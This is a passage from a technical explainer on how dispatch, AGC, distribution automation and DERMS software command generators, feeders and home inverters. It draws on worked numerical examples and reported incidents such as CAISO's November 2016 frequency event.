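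An ICCP fault can therefore disrupt grid monitoring as well as communication. In the 2020 case above, two groups of ICCP servers supplied contradictory information, and the state estimator stopped. In 2023, NERC reported on an organisation whose firewalls had only partly switched over to their backups. ICCP data became intermittent, and operators lost monitoring for more than 30 minutes before they moved to the backup control centre.

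### AGC and area control error

AGC uses far less information than dispatch. It calculates whether the area is producing too much or too little from the flows to neighbouring areas and the grid's frequency. When generation falls short of demand across an interconnected grid, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Governors, the speed controllers at power stations, respond within seconds and stop the fall, but AGC is needed to bring the frequency back to normal over the following minutes.

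The number it works with is the area control error (ACE), in megawatts:

ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B(FA − FS)

- NIA is actual net interchange, the sum of the flows on all the lines to neighbouring areas. Exports are positive.
- NIS is scheduled net interchange, the export or import that the areas have agreed.
- B is the area's frequency bias, its obligation to help hold the frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. It is a negative number, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz.
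- FA is the actual frequency and FS the scheduled one, normally 60 Hz in North America.

NERC's full formula also subtracts a correction for metering error. In the western grid it adds another, which helps electric clocks keep correct time.

The frequency term stops AGC from reversing the governors' response. Suppose an area has a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz and is exporting exactly its scheduled 500 MW. A generator in another area fails, the frequency falls from 60 to 59.98 Hz, and local governors add 10 MW, which flows out of the area. If ACE included only the export error, it would be 10 MW, and AGC would cut the area's generation. With the frequency term, ACE is 10 − 10 = 0, so AGC leaves the extra generation in place.

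In a second example, the same area has scheduled 500 MW but is exporting only 480, again at 59.98 Hz:

ACE = (480 − 500) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60) = −20 − 10 = −30 MW

If an area's net exports are 20 MW below schedule and it must supply another 10 MW to help restore frequency, it is 30 MW short. If three generators share corrections in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 percent, automatic generation control (AGC) raises their output by 15, 9 and 6 MW. A real controller would probably smooth the signal and spread the change over several cycles, since demand may return to its earlier level without any correction.

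Nobody approves the commands that an EMS sends to generators. NERC requires the EMS to calculate area control error (ACE) at least every six seconds. Some automatic generation control (AGC) systems send pulses that raise or lower a generator's output slightly, so a single wrong pulse does little harm. Others send a setpoint in megawatts, and a single wrong setpoint can command any level of output.

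### A frequency reading that sticks

Now let the frequency reading stick at 59.90 Hz while the true frequency stays at 59.98. The calculation becomes

ACE = (480 − 500) − 10 × (−50) × (59.90 − 60) = −20 − 50 = −70 MW

Automatic generation control (AGC) raises the three generators by 35, 21 and 14 MW, a total of 70 MW, which is 40 MW too much. Every setpoint comes from the right program, goes to the right power station and looks normal. State estimation doesn't catch the error, because AGC normally takes its frequency and interchange readings directly from telemetry.

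The error stops growing because the interchange meters still work. As the generators respond, the measured export rises, and the calculated ACE reaches zero at 550 MW. The correct export would be 510 MW, so the area holds a 40 MW surplus for as long as the reading is stuck.

Texas and Quebec have no such backstop, because each is a single balancing area that controls to frequency alone. If the frequency reading stuck at a low value, ACE would stay negative whatever the generators did, and AGC would keep raising their output until it reached some other limit. A stuck interchange reading could have much the same effect in an area with neighbours.

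### Guards on the data and on the output

The most direct guard against a stuck frequency meter is a second meter. If the second meter reads 59.98 Hz, the two differ by 0.08 Hz, which is 80 times the 0.001 Hz accuracy that NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* requires. That standard, which FERC (2017) approved, requires frequency metering to be available 99.95% of the year, leaving at most about four and a half hours without it, but doesn't require a second meter. An earlier version, NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (2005), required redundant and independent meters. In the British Columbia edition of *Automatic Generation Control*, the backup had to take over automatically when the system detected that the main meter had failed. A stuck meter still supplies a number, so software has to compare the two meters to find the fault.

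NERC requires the operator to have data-quality flags that show missing or invalid data in the ACE calculation. Software can easily flag a meter that stops reporting, but a frozen reading may arrive still flagged as good. Because the frequency of a real grid never stays still for long, software can catch a frozen frequency reading by flagging any value that hasn't changed at all for several scans.

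NERC requires neighbouring areas to use a common source for the interchange readings on each line between them. Both control rooms therefore use the same reading, but that reading can still be wrong. If a shared meter reads 20 MW too low, the exporting area raises its output by 20 MW and the importing area lowers its own by 20 MW. Supply still matches demand, but the line carries 20 MW more than either operator can see. Areas must also compare these readings with separate hourly energy figures, which should reveal a persistent error of this kind.

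Ramp and capacity limits restrict the generators' output instead. If the first generator can increase its output by only 7 MW a minute, the mistaken 35 MW increase takes five minutes. If the third generator has only 10 MW to spare, its output rises by 10 MW rather than 14.

AGC can also suspend itself when an input is invalid or ACE is implausibly large, and an operator can suspend it by hand. The generators then typically hold their last setpoints while their governors keep responding to frequency. The ACE of −70 MW in the example would probably not be large enough to trigger a suspension alone. Suspending AGC also has a drawback, because demand keeps changing while the setpoints stay fixed. The 2005 standard required balancing authorities to run AGC continuously unless doing so harmed reliability, and to adjust generation manually if AGC failed.

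The power station's own controller can also apply range and rate limits, but it can't detect that an instruction for 35 MW should have been for 15 MW, because it has no data on the area's exports or schedule.

### Zero-megawatt setpoints and an 81-character alarm

AGC has acted on bad data on a real grid. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes an organisation that updated its network model every quarter and moved it into its EMS using software from two vendors and an in-house tool. After one update, a translation error caused AGC to send invalid setpoints, some of them zero megawatts, to the organisation's generators, and ACE moved outside its normal range.

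The operators restored the previous model, warned their neighbours, cut pump load and made group calls telling generators to increase output. After finding the error, they fixed AGC for the new model. Guards on the frequency and interchange readings would not have prevented this failure, because it did not involve those readings. Hatch recommends comparing every field of a new model with the old one and running the EMS programs on the new model in a test system before it goes live.

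A software fault can also stop AGC altogether. NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes an organisation with two fully redundant control centres. On 10 December 2019, staff installed a weekly software update at both. The update let an alarm message show five-digit numbers instead of four-digit ones, which lengthened the text from 79 characters to 81. The program had reserved room for only 80, so when the alarm came up, a critical AGC task stopped. The dispatcher switched to the other control centre, where the same alarm stopped the same task four minutes after the first failure.

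The dispatcher then called the power stations and told them to hold their output. Programmers got AGC running again by making it ignore the alarm, and later shortened the message to 72 characters. The second control centre would have protected against a fire or a broken server, but not against a fault in the software both were running. NERC now advises operators to run new software in parallel for a while before giving it control and before installing it at the other centre.

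Testing doesn't catch every problem. In a case NERC published in 2022, antivirus software made one organisation's EMS servers unresponsive. The problem hadn't appeared on the test servers because they handled far less file traffic than the live ones.

### How a forecast or a line rating moves generation

In the dispatch example, a hot afternoon reduces the safe flow on the lines to the city from 700 to 600 MW. A person or program enters the new rating. At the next run, the distant power station's setpoint falls to 600 MW and the local one's rises to 300 MW, which raises the cost by $3,000 an hour. No breaker has moved, and whoever entered the rating may not be permitted to command either power station.

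Forecasts also affect generation. If the demand forecast rises from 900 to 950 MW, dispatch orders another 50 MW. Longer-range forecasts help determine which power stations start up. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, already uses machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). An AI system that produces such forecasts could therefore influence generation without being able to send a command.

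AGC corrects a forecast error much better than a wrong line limit. If the forecast is 50 MW too high, the surplus shows up in ACE, and AGC can lower generation. If somebody enters 700 MW for lines that can safely carry 600, ACE stays at zero because supply and demand still match. ACE contains no information about the lines inside an area. Contingency analysis won't detect the overload either if it uses the same wrong rating.

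California had a large failure of this sort on 9 November 2016. *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event* (Traweek, 2017) gives the account of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), where Traweek ran system operations. The trouble began with a faulty transfer of data on nomograms, which are operating limits that depend on more than one quantity, such as the combined flow on two lines. From 11:15, the software that plans generation in 15-minute steps kept failing because its inputs were inconsistent. It used the results of its last good run instead, which ended at 13:00.

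There were no results for the hour after that, and the software treated their absence as a decision to shut generators down. A faulty run at 12:23 produced many unwanted shutdown instructions and 313 start-up instructions. Operators began trying to block them at 12:30, but many had already gone out, so they had to telephone power stations to cancel them. Dispatch instructions then cut generation by 2,500 MW in 12 minutes. At 13:45 ACE reached −3,227 MW and the frequency fell to 59.834 Hz. This was still above 59.5 Hz, where automatic disconnection of customers in the western grid starts, according to the Western Interstate Energy Board (2016), but the reliability coordinator ordered CAISO to disconnect 1,000 MW of load. It withdrew the order at 13:52 as generation recovered.

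Traweek explains why CAISO's controls for stopping bad instructions worked poorly. Operators could nominally veto the software throughout, but they still lost more than an hour to it. They had to press the abort button before a countdown ended, or the instructions went out. One attempt to abort stopped the message to the power stations but still passed the instruction to the market software. The automatic block didn't cover start-ups and shutdowns, and several displays were slow to respond.

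CAISO repaired the data transfer. It also planned to extend the automatic block to start-ups and shutdowns, and to make the software reuse its last good solution when its data is bad. Hackman (2017), in *Lessons Learned Summary*, describes what appears to be the same event without naming the operator. He concludes that a system operator or a generator operator should be able to override automated dispatch signals, and advises operators to test those manual controls periodically and practise using them under various conditions.

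## How distribution software and DERMS command feeders, inverters, batteries and loads

Dispatch and AGC set the output of large power stations. Distribution software operates feeders, the medium-voltage lines that leave a substation and typically supply hundreds or thousands of customers each. DERMS sends limits to solar inverters, batteries and car chargers on customers' premises. Some utilities already let software switch their feeders without a person approving each command. Commands to customers' devices are less reliable, because they often pass through internet connections and company servers that the utility doesn't control.

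### Restoring supply after a fault

When a tree falls on a feeder, the substation breaker trips and everyone on the feeder can lose supply, even though only one section is damaged. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software reconnects the undamaged sections. It requires switches that divide the feeder into sections and at least one normally open tie switch that can connect the feeder to a neighbouring one.

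Suppose a feeder has four sections with 500 customers each, and the tree falls on the second. Sensors report that fault current entered the second section but not the third. The software opens the switches at both ends of the second section, closes the substation breaker to restore the first, and closes the tie switch to supply the third and fourth from the neighbouring feeder. Now 1,500 customers have power again, and the repair crew knows which section to search. An automated sequence like this typically takes less than a minute, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014).

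The hard part is deciding whether the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra load. Oracle's *Fault Location, Isolation and Service Restoration (FLISR)*, the manual for a commercial product, describes how its software does this. The software waits for a lockout signal, which means the tripped device has stopped trying to reclose automatically. It then calculates the feeder's flows from the load just before the fault, since meters on the dead sections now read zero. The software repeats the calculation for every possible switching plan, using present and expected loads, and compares the plans by the limits they would break and the spare capacity they would leave.

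The calculation also has to account for rooftop solar. If the third and fourth sections drew 2 MW from the feeder while their solar panels produced another 1 MW, customers were using 3 MW. Inverters shut down in an outage and take a few minutes to reconnect, so the neighbouring feeder must supply the full 3 MW at first. If that feeder has only 2.5 MW of spare capacity, a plan based on the 2 MW measured before the outage would overload it. Oracle's software includes DERs on the faulted section in its calculation.

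The breaker command in the earlier two-line example went out without such a study. A study before every command is practical for FLISR because a feeder has few switches and therefore few possible plans.

FLISR sends ordinary commands to open and close switches. Oracle lists tags, earthing connections and the presence of crews as conditions that can stop these commands, and lost communication can also stop them. NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility in the Department of Energy's report, found places where its radio coverage was inadequate for FLISR. Flat batteries in the field equipment were another common problem.

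The department collected results for 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014. Compared with estimates of what would have happened otherwise, FLISR cut the number of customers who lost power for more than five minutes by about 45%, and the total minutes without power by about 51%. (The headline totals, 270,000 customers and 38 million minutes, are larger than the sums of the report's own tables, about 208,000 and 18 million, so the percentages are safer to use.)

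Some of the utilities ran FLISR in a closed loop, and others had an operator validate each plan. The closed-loop operations cut the number of customers interrupted by 55%, and the validated ones by 35%. Much of this gap comes from how interruptions are counted. Validation can take five minutes or more, and the industry counts a customer as interrupted from the fifth minute. A customer who gets power back after six minutes therefore counts as a full interruption but adds only six minutes to the total time without power. The gap in that total is much smaller, with a 53% cut for closed-loop operations and 47% for validated ones. The utilities also had different feeders, so the comparison is still rough.

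NSTAR moved to closed-loop operation in stages. At first, its operators worked out each switching sequence themselves. Later, software proposed sequences based on simulations, and operators validated them before any switch moved. After testing all 166 of its schemes this way, NSTAR let the software release the commands in 2013. When the department published its report, CenterPoint, in Houston, still required validation and planned to test full automation on a few feeders first. Closed-loop FLISR has since become fairly common. National Grid's system covers feeders serving a fifth of its Massachusetts customers, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *National Grid's implementation of fault location isolation & service restoration (FLISR)* (2025).

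### Holding voltage along a feeder

Voltage normally falls along a feeder as customers draw power from it. The drop over a stretch of line is approximately

ΔV ≈ (R·P + X·Q) / V

P is the power flowing towards the customers, and Q is the reactive power, which motors and other equipment exchange with the grid without consuming it. R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and V is its voltage. A capacitor bank near the customers supplies reactive power locally, which reduces Q on the line and therefore the voltage drop. When solar homes export more than their neighbours use, P becomes negative and the voltage can rise along the feeder, which is one of the main reasons utilities limit exports.

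Software that optimizes voltage and reactive power, often called volt-VAR optimization, reads the voltages along the feeder and the positions of transformer taps and capacitor switches. It searches for settings that keep every customer's voltage within limits while reducing losses or demand. Its commands move a tap one step, or connect or disconnect a capacitor bank. Newer systems can also send inverters a reactive-power setpoint.

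Many appliances use slightly less power at a lower voltage, so some utilities run their feeders near the bottom of the permitted range. Suppose the range is 114 to 126 volts, and a feeder delivers 124 volts to the nearest customer and 118 to the farthest. The software can lower the voltage along the feeder by 3 volts, or about 2.5%, leaving the farthest customer at 115. If each 1% reduction in voltage cuts consumption by 0.8%, the feeder uses 2% less. Demand also changes with the weather, so utilities often measure the saving by running the software on alternate days. They usually find savings of a few percent at most.

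A stuck reading can mislead this software much as it misled AGC. If the meter at the far end still reads 118 volts after the actual voltage has dropped to 115, the software may lower the voltage by another 3 volts, leaving that customer at 112. Utilities therefore typically make the software stop when it loses readings or when someone has switched the feeder into a layout its model doesn't cover. Control of the taps and capacitors then returns to local controllers with fixed settings. FLISR can also change the layout in this way, so the two programs need the same up-to-date model.

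### From registration to the meter reading

DERMS commands are unusually well documented in Australia, where one in three households has rooftop solar. Utilities there use CSIP-AUS, a national version of the international standard IEEE 2030.5. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025) describes how a utility's server communicates with a client, the software that acts for a device.

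1. **Registration.** The client connects with a digital certificate that identifies it, and the utility links the device to the customer's connection point. An on-site test confirms that the system reports accurate readings and obeys commands. It also catches sensors that an installer has fitted backwards, which could make an exporting home look like an importing one.

2. **Grouping.** The server assigns each device to one or more programs, each with its own list of commands. A utility might group devices by feeder, for example. If FLISR moves a section to another feeder and the groups don't change with it, the homes there receive limits calculated for the wrong line.

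3. **Forecast.** The utility estimates how much its customers will use and how much solar power they will produce in each coming interval. A cloud that arrives early or late makes the estimate wrong.

4. **Calculation.** The DERMS works out how much the homes can export or import without overloading equipment or breaking voltage limits. In a few trials, AI-based low-voltage controllers do similar work.

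5. **Dispatch.** A SCADA system sends a command when the operator presses Execute, but a CSIP-AUS client normally has to ask for its commands. By default it asks every five minutes, so a new limit can wait that long before the device learns of it. Larger clients can subscribe to updates instead.

6. **Verification.** The client reports when it receives a command, when the device starts responding and when it finishes. It also sends power readings from the site.

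The first of these reports, that the client received the command, doesn't show that the command reached the home, because the client may be running in a company's cloud and can send the report even with no working link to the home. The power readings are better evidence, but they are averages over an interval, commonly five minutes. A home with a 3 kW export limit could export 10 kW for a minute and a half, then nothing for three and a half minutes, and still report an average of 3 kW. A utility looking for brief overloads also needs measurements on its own transformer or feeder.

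### Export limits, generation limits and stronger commands

An export limit applies where the home meets the grid, so it doesn't restrict the solar power that the household uses itself. If the panels produce 8 kW and the household is using 5 kW, the home exports 3 kW and complies with a 3 kW limit. An import limit restricts power drawn from the grid, but only for devices that the client manages. It can slow a car charger but not switch off the oven.

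A generation limit is stricter because it doesn't account for the power other appliances use. It applies to the net output of the managed devices, so with a 3 kW limit the panels can produce 4 kW while a managed battery charges at 1 kW. The limit doesn't apply to a second solar system that the client doesn't manage. To calculate the effect of a command, a utility therefore needs to know which devices in each home will respond to it.

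The two strongest commands are de-energise, which stops all managed devices from producing or consuming power, and disconnect, which also separates them electrically from the grid. Either can backfire by shutting off useful demand. For example, if a utility has too little demand on a sunny day and de-energises a battery charging at 5 kW along with the solar panels, it loses 5 kW of demand it needs. The working group warns utilities to check for this before using either command.

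### Routes to the device

Utilities reach customers' devices in several ways. An inverter can run its own client and communicate directly with the utility's server. A small gateway in the home can receive the utility's instructions and pass them to the inverter. Or the client can run in the cloud of a manufacturer or another company, which receives the limit from the utility and sends its own instruction to the device. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes a trial by two Australian utilities that used the last two routes. The technology company SwitchDin supplied a gateway for inverters that couldn't use CSIP-AUS themselves, while the manufacturer Fronius connected its inverters through its cloud, with no extra hardware in the home.

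The cloud route is convenient, but the standard applies only as far as the cloud. From there to the inverter, messages typically use the manufacturer's own format, and the utility has to trust the company to translate a 3 kW limit correctly.

| Standard | Where it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2030.5 | Between the utility's server and a device, gateway or cloud | Carries limits, schedules, readings and responses |
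| OpenADR | Between a utility and a customer's or aggregator's system | Announces prices and requests to change demand |
| SunSpec Modbus | Usually between a gateway and an inverter on the same site | Gives readings and settings a common layout in the inverter's memory |
| IEEE 1547 | At the DER itself | Sets how it responds to voltage and frequency, and which communication interfaces it must offer |

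The word "aggregator" has two meanings. In the energy business, it is a company that runs customers' devices as a block, or virtual power plant. In CSIP-AUS, it is only a cloud service that handles communications for many devices. One company can do both, but the roles give it different powers. The communications service should pass on the utility's limit unchanged. An energy aggregator asked to reduce demand by 2 MW chooses which devices to use, and the utility may never see that choice. If most of those devices are on one feeder, the total reduction can be correct even though the effect on that feeder is much larger than intended.

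When several companies send commands to the same home, the client needs a rule for resolving conflicts. In CSIP-AUS, each program has a priority number, and the client follows the program with the lowest number. The limits in the customer's network connection contract take precedence over a virtual power plant's commands, so an aggregator that wants a battery to export 5 kW can't override a 3 kW limit from the network.

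The rule leaves a gap when a higher-priority command ends before the one it overrode. Suppose a client has a 5 kW limit for the whole afternoon, and a higher-priority command imposes 1.5 kW from two to three o'clock. Under the older California guide that CSIP-AUS builds on, the client shouldn't return to the 5 kW limit at three, but under the 2023 edition of IEEE 2030.5 it should. The working group prefers the newer behaviour but accepts either during the transition. It advises utilities not to issue commands that overlap in this way, because two neighbouring homes could both comply and still have different limits after three.

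### Dynamic operating envelopes

For years, utilities gave each solar home a fixed export limit, typically 5 to 10 kW in Australia. Because the limit applied all year, they had to set it for the worst hour, usually on a mild, sunny spring day. As more homes installed panels, some new customers got a limit of zero. A dynamic operating envelope replaces the fixed limit with one that changes with the state of the local network.

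Suppose a feeder can accept 600 kW from 200 solar homes at noon. If the utility divides this equally, each home may export 3 kW. If 20 homes miss the update, whether the feeder stays within 600 kW depends on the limit those homes are using.

| The 20 homes that missed the update | Their exports | Exports of the other 180 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have obeyed the 3 kW limit | 60 kW | 540 kW | 600 kW |
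| Keep exporting 10 kW | 200 kW | 540 kW | 740 kW |
| Fall back to a default of 1.5 kW | 30 kW | 540 kW | 570 kW |

A tenth of the homes can push the feeder almost a quarter over its limit, even though the DERMS calculated every home's limit correctly. With the fallback, the same failure leaves 30 kW to spare. If the utility noticed the missing readings and knew which homes were offline and still exporting 10 kW, it could also lower the limit for the other 180 to about 2.2 kW each, since (600 − 200) / 180 ≈ 2.2. Customers with working connections would then export less to make up for the homes that were offline.

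Equal shares are simple but can waste capacity, because exports from a home at the far end of a feeder usually raise the voltage more than exports from one near the substation. A utility could allow more exports in total by favouring the nearer homes, but customers farther away might reasonably resent this. *Prosumer-Driven Optimisation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compares several ways to divide the capacity and proposes one led by customers.

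The limits have rarely restricted exports. Customers in the South Australian part of the trial got a limit between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase (most homes have one phase and some have three). On average, their limit was 10 kW, or the full capacity of their system, 99.4% of the time. IEEFA's *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024) reports the same utility's modelling for a wider rollout, in which the limit was below 10 kW about 2% of the time. Both figures depend on how many homes share the network, and they could worsen as more people install panels.

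Under SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*, customers who prefer a fixed limit can still have one, but it is only 0 to 1.5 kW per phase, depending on the area. During the trial, 36% of eligible customers chose the flexible option. More than 85% chose it in the standard rollout, after South Australia had required new solar installations to support flexible exports.

### What happens when the connection fails

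South Australia uses the fallback in the example. The state government's *Questions and answers for industry* explains that when an inverter loses communication, it automatically applies a lower export level until the link returns. SolarQuotes' *Dynamic solar connections explained*, a guide for solar customers, gives that level as 1.5 kW.

However, the fallback may not start as soon as the connection fails. CSIP-AUS requires each client to be able to store at least 24 scheduled commands, and a client that goes offline must finish its stored schedule before reverting to the default. If the utility publishes limits in half-hour steps, 24 of them cover 12 hours. A home that loses its connection at 7 a.m., with a stored limit of 10 kW for noon, may still export 10 kW at noon. So the 740 kW case could occur even if all 20 offline homes follow the rules.

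Without stored schedules, a brief internet failure across a city would send thousands of homes to 1.5 kW at nearly the same time, and the grid would lose their exports just as quickly. As a compromise, the working group recommends that the utility set the later limits in each schedule progressively closer to the default, so that a home that stays offline moves towards a limit that is safe without fresh information.

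After a power cut, unlike after a lost internet connection, the client must delete its stored commands, start from the default limit and ask the server for new commands, because the electricity network may have changed by the time supply returns. The inverter must wait a minute after power returns before generating, and then increase its output gradually. An attack can also cut communication, as happened at wind and solar sites in Poland in December 2025.

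### Ramp and ride-through settings

Even a correct limit can cause problems if thousands of devices respond at once. Raising the limit for the 200 homes from 1.5 to 10 kW could add 1,700 kW to the feeder within seconds. A ramp setting spreads the change over time. The Australian inverter standard uses a default of 16.67% of rated power per minute, so a 10 kW inverter takes about five minutes to return from 10 kW to its 1.5 kW default.

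Utilities can set a different ramp for a particular command, and some devices can't follow a ramp because they only switch on or off. A slow ramp also delays the response in an emergency. If the feeder in the example is at 740 kW when the 20 homes start to fall back, and each home has a 10 kW inverter, their exports take a little over four minutes to drop by the necessary 140 kW.

Ride-through settings keep an inverter connected during a brief dip in voltage or frequency on the wider grid, so that a fault on one line doesn't also disconnect a whole region's solar power. IEEE 1547 includes ride-through requirements. The inverter applies these settings without a message from the DERMS, much as a governor acts at a power station without AGC. If someone changes the settings remotely, the change may have no effect until the next disturbance, perhaps weeks later.

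According to the Australian National University (ANU, 2025), Australia's 2025 procedures for testing whether devices follow written requirements now cover loss of communication, ramp rates and which command takes priority when commands conflict.

### Australia's emergency backstop

A utility sets export limits mainly to protect its own lines, while the emergency backstop protects the whole power system on days when solar output is so high and demand so low that operators risk losing control. AEMO works out how much demand each network area must keep on the grid and tells the local utilities, which then reduce rooftop solar output.

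The utility can begin with a zero export limit, which lets homes keep using their own solar power. A zero generation limit stops that use too, and de-energising or disconnecting the equipment is a last resort. As of May 2025, Victoria and Western Australia were using CSIP-AUS for emergency solar control, and New South Wales planned to do so in 2026. The rules, including which older systems are exempt, vary by state.

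This is the most powerful command in distribution that a single organisation can send. If 100,000 homes are exporting 3 kW each, a zero export limit removes 300 MW, as much as shutting down a fair-sized power station. At the right time this keeps the grid stable, but an hour later, with clouds over the city and demand rising, the same command would be a very large error. The server, certificates and inverters would process it the same way in both cases. Polling and ramps would spread the effect over several minutes but would not stop it.

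### Germany's guaranteed minimum

Section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act lets network operators reduce the consumption of heat pumps, car chargers, batteries and air conditioning when a local network is close to overload, but not below a guaranteed minimum. In return, operators can no longer refuse or delay connecting a heat pump or charger because the network might be too weak. The rules have applied since 1 January 2024, according to the German regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2023).

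An operator may reduce a device to 4.2 kW but may not switch it off, and ordinary household use is exempt. If 100 chargers on one network are each drawing 11 kW, the operator can cut their combined load by at most 680 kW, from 1,100 kW to 420 kW. Most drivers could still charge enough in two hours for a 50-kilometre trip.

The rules also let operators limit devices only when state estimation based on real-time measurements shows an overload, and only for as long as the problem lasts. For at most 24 months, operators that lack such measurements may use forecasts instead. Operators must publish each intervention, which lets outsiders see where the network is too weak and whether an operator intervenes too often.

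Customers can choose whether the operator sends commands to each device or sets one limit for all the controllable devices, which the home's energy manager then divides among them. The single limit applies to power from the grid, so a home with solar panels can charge its car faster than the limit alone would allow. Manufacturers have begun to build in the necessary connection. Elli (2025), a Volkswagen brand, declares that one of its chargers accepts consumption limits through EEBUS, a standard interface for devices in the home.

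The 4.2 kW floor is primarily a legal duty on the operator. It also stops an erroneous 0 kW command if the charger, or the control box in front of it, rejects any value below 4.2 kW. If only the operator's software enforces the floor, an error in that software or a command sent by another route can bypass it.

### The manufacturer's cloud as a second route

Many inverters connect to their manufacturer's cloud even when the utility doesn't use it. Owners check their solar output there, and manufacturers use it to diagnose faults and update software. The same connection can often be used to change settings or stop the device. So even if a utility has careful rules for its own commands, another company may be able to reach the same inverter without going through the DERMS.

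An incident in November 2024 showed how much inverter owners depend on the manufacturer. Inverters made by Deye, a Chinese company, stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. The message also referred to Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters containing Deye hardware and software. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, responded on 19 November to reports of what it called unauthorized shutdowns.

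The cause is disputed. According to heise online's German news report *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that it hadn't controlled the devices remotely and that only a few had shown the message. Deye said the inverters regularly check their own authorization, and that these had failed the check because they weren't certified for sale in the United States. Sol-Ark said that the affected devices weren't its own brand and that it had no control over Deye's actions. BornCity's blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* attributes the shutdown to Deye and reports that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. If that is right, the shutdown depended in some way on the connection, but the post is a secondary account and Deye says that no other region was affected.

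In either version, the equipment stopped because of a rule its manufacturer had written, without any request from an owner or utility. An automatic check can also affect many devices at once, because they all run the same software. The utility's only sign might be a sudden drop in solar output that its DERMS hadn't ordered. Limiting the utility's own commands to a few megawatts at a time wouldn't prevent such a drop.

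Some of these clouds connect to enough devices to make this a concern for the wider grid. In *60 Hurts per Second*, the security company Bitdefender found weaknesses in the platforms of Deye and Solarman and linked them to about 195 gigawatts of solar power worldwide. That figure is the capacity of the plants involved and doesn't measure how much of it anyone could have commanded at one moment.

The United States has responded by restricting foreign-produced inverters. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the country's communications regulator, added them to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The government reasoned that weaknesses in their remote connections "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". On 20 August, a second notice from the FCC (2026) narrowed the entry to inverters that operate in parallel with the grid and can accept a remote connection,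 wired or wireless. It also exempted some that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit.

The listing prevents new models from getting the authorization they need, unless the government grants an exception. It leaves already installed inverters in place, and the FCC lets manufacturers keep sending them software updates that reduce harm to consumers. The listing also sorts inverters by where they were made, so a domestic inverter with a cloud connection still gives its manufacturer a route to the device that bypasses the utility.

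## How the grid limits the damage from a wrong command

A manufacturer's shutdown of its inverters bypasses all the utility's checks, and an erroneous command from the control room may pass them all. The damage then depends on how the rest of the grid responds. Protection relays disconnect faulty or overloaded equipment, remedial action schemes make corrections engineers prepared in advance, and under-frequency load shedding cuts off some customers to keep the others supplied. These all react to electrical conditions, whoever caused them. Control rooms also have human safeguards meant to catch mistakes before a command goes out.

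### What a protection relay can and can't limit

Many transmission lines have distance relays, which divide the voltage at one end of the line by the current flowing into it and trip the breaker if the ratio falls below a setting. Suppose a line normally carries 1,000 amperes at 220 kilovolts to ground, a ratio of 220 ohms. A nearby short circuit might cut the voltage to 110 kilovolts and raise the current to 10,000 amperes, reducing the ratio to 11 ohms and tripping the breaker. A severe overload can also lower the ratio enough to trip a relay. At 2,500 amperes and 200 kilovolts the ratio is 80 ohms, which may trip a relay with a long reach, set to back up the relays on neighbouring lines.

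In the earlier example, an erroneous command left 800 MW on a line that could carry 600. Depending on its settings, a relay might trip that line within seconds, after some minutes or not at all. A trip would protect the conductors, but customers would lose their supply because the power in that example has no other path. In a network with other paths, the flow moves to them and may overload another line, whose relay then trips too. Such a cascade can black out a region even when every relay works correctly to protect equipment.

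A relay also does nothing about a wrong command that creates no abnormal reading. If a dispatcher opens the only breaker supplying a town, the current drops to zero, which doesn't look like a fault, and the town stays dark until somebody closes the breaker. Similarly, if the two parallel lines carry 250 MW each and the dispatcher opens one by mistake, the other carries 500 MW, which is within its limit, and every relay reads normal values. The network no longer meets the N-1 rule, but no relay acts, because relays respond only to present conditions and not to the risk of another failure.

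### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme (Europeans often call it a special protection scheme) automatically disconnects generation or load after a particular event. Suppose a power station sends out 900 MW over two lines that can each carry 600 MW. If one line fails, the scheme disconnects 300 MW of generation within a fraction of a second, before the other line overheats. Without the scheme, operators would have to limit the station to 600 MW all the time.

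With the extra 300 MW, the network is secure only while the scheme works. If somebody disarms it and leaves the station at 900 MW, the next line failure causes the overload that the scheme was meant to prevent. Whether the scheme responds to an operator's mistake depends on what triggers it. A scheme that reads breaker positions would also cut generation after a dispatcher opened the line by hand, but one that waits for a relay's trip signal would not.

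Engineers can prepare only for events they have thought of. On 4 November 2006, line trips in Germany split the continental European grid into three parts, and the disturbance reached North Africa. The *Final Report* by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission operators, describes how Morocco lost its link to Spain and then separated from Algeria and Tunisia. Those two countries were left with more generation than they needed, and their frequency rose to 50.16 Hz. The surplus pushed the flow on a line into Tunisia above 150 MW, the threshold at which a scheme there was set to disconnect customers, so it disconnected 31 MW of them even though the system had more than enough power.

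### Under-frequency load shedding

When generation falls far short of demand, the frequency drops too fast for AGC to help. The initial rate is approximately

df/dt ≈ −f₀ΔP / (2HP)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the shortfall and P is the total generation. H measures inertia as the number of seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply P. In the 2006 split, western Europe was generating 182,700 MW and lost 8,940 MW of imports from the east. If H was about five seconds, the frequency would have started falling at a quarter of a hertz per second. It fell more slowly, reaching about 49 Hz in eight seconds, because some reserves responded at once.

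An operator cannot decide within eight seconds which customers to disconnect, so relays in distribution substations measure the frequency and open feeders when it falls below set values. UCTE's rules at the time called for disconnecting 10% to 20% of consumption at 49 Hz, then more in steps as the frequency fell towards 47.5 Hz. Pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to pump water uphill, could disconnect their pumps earlier.

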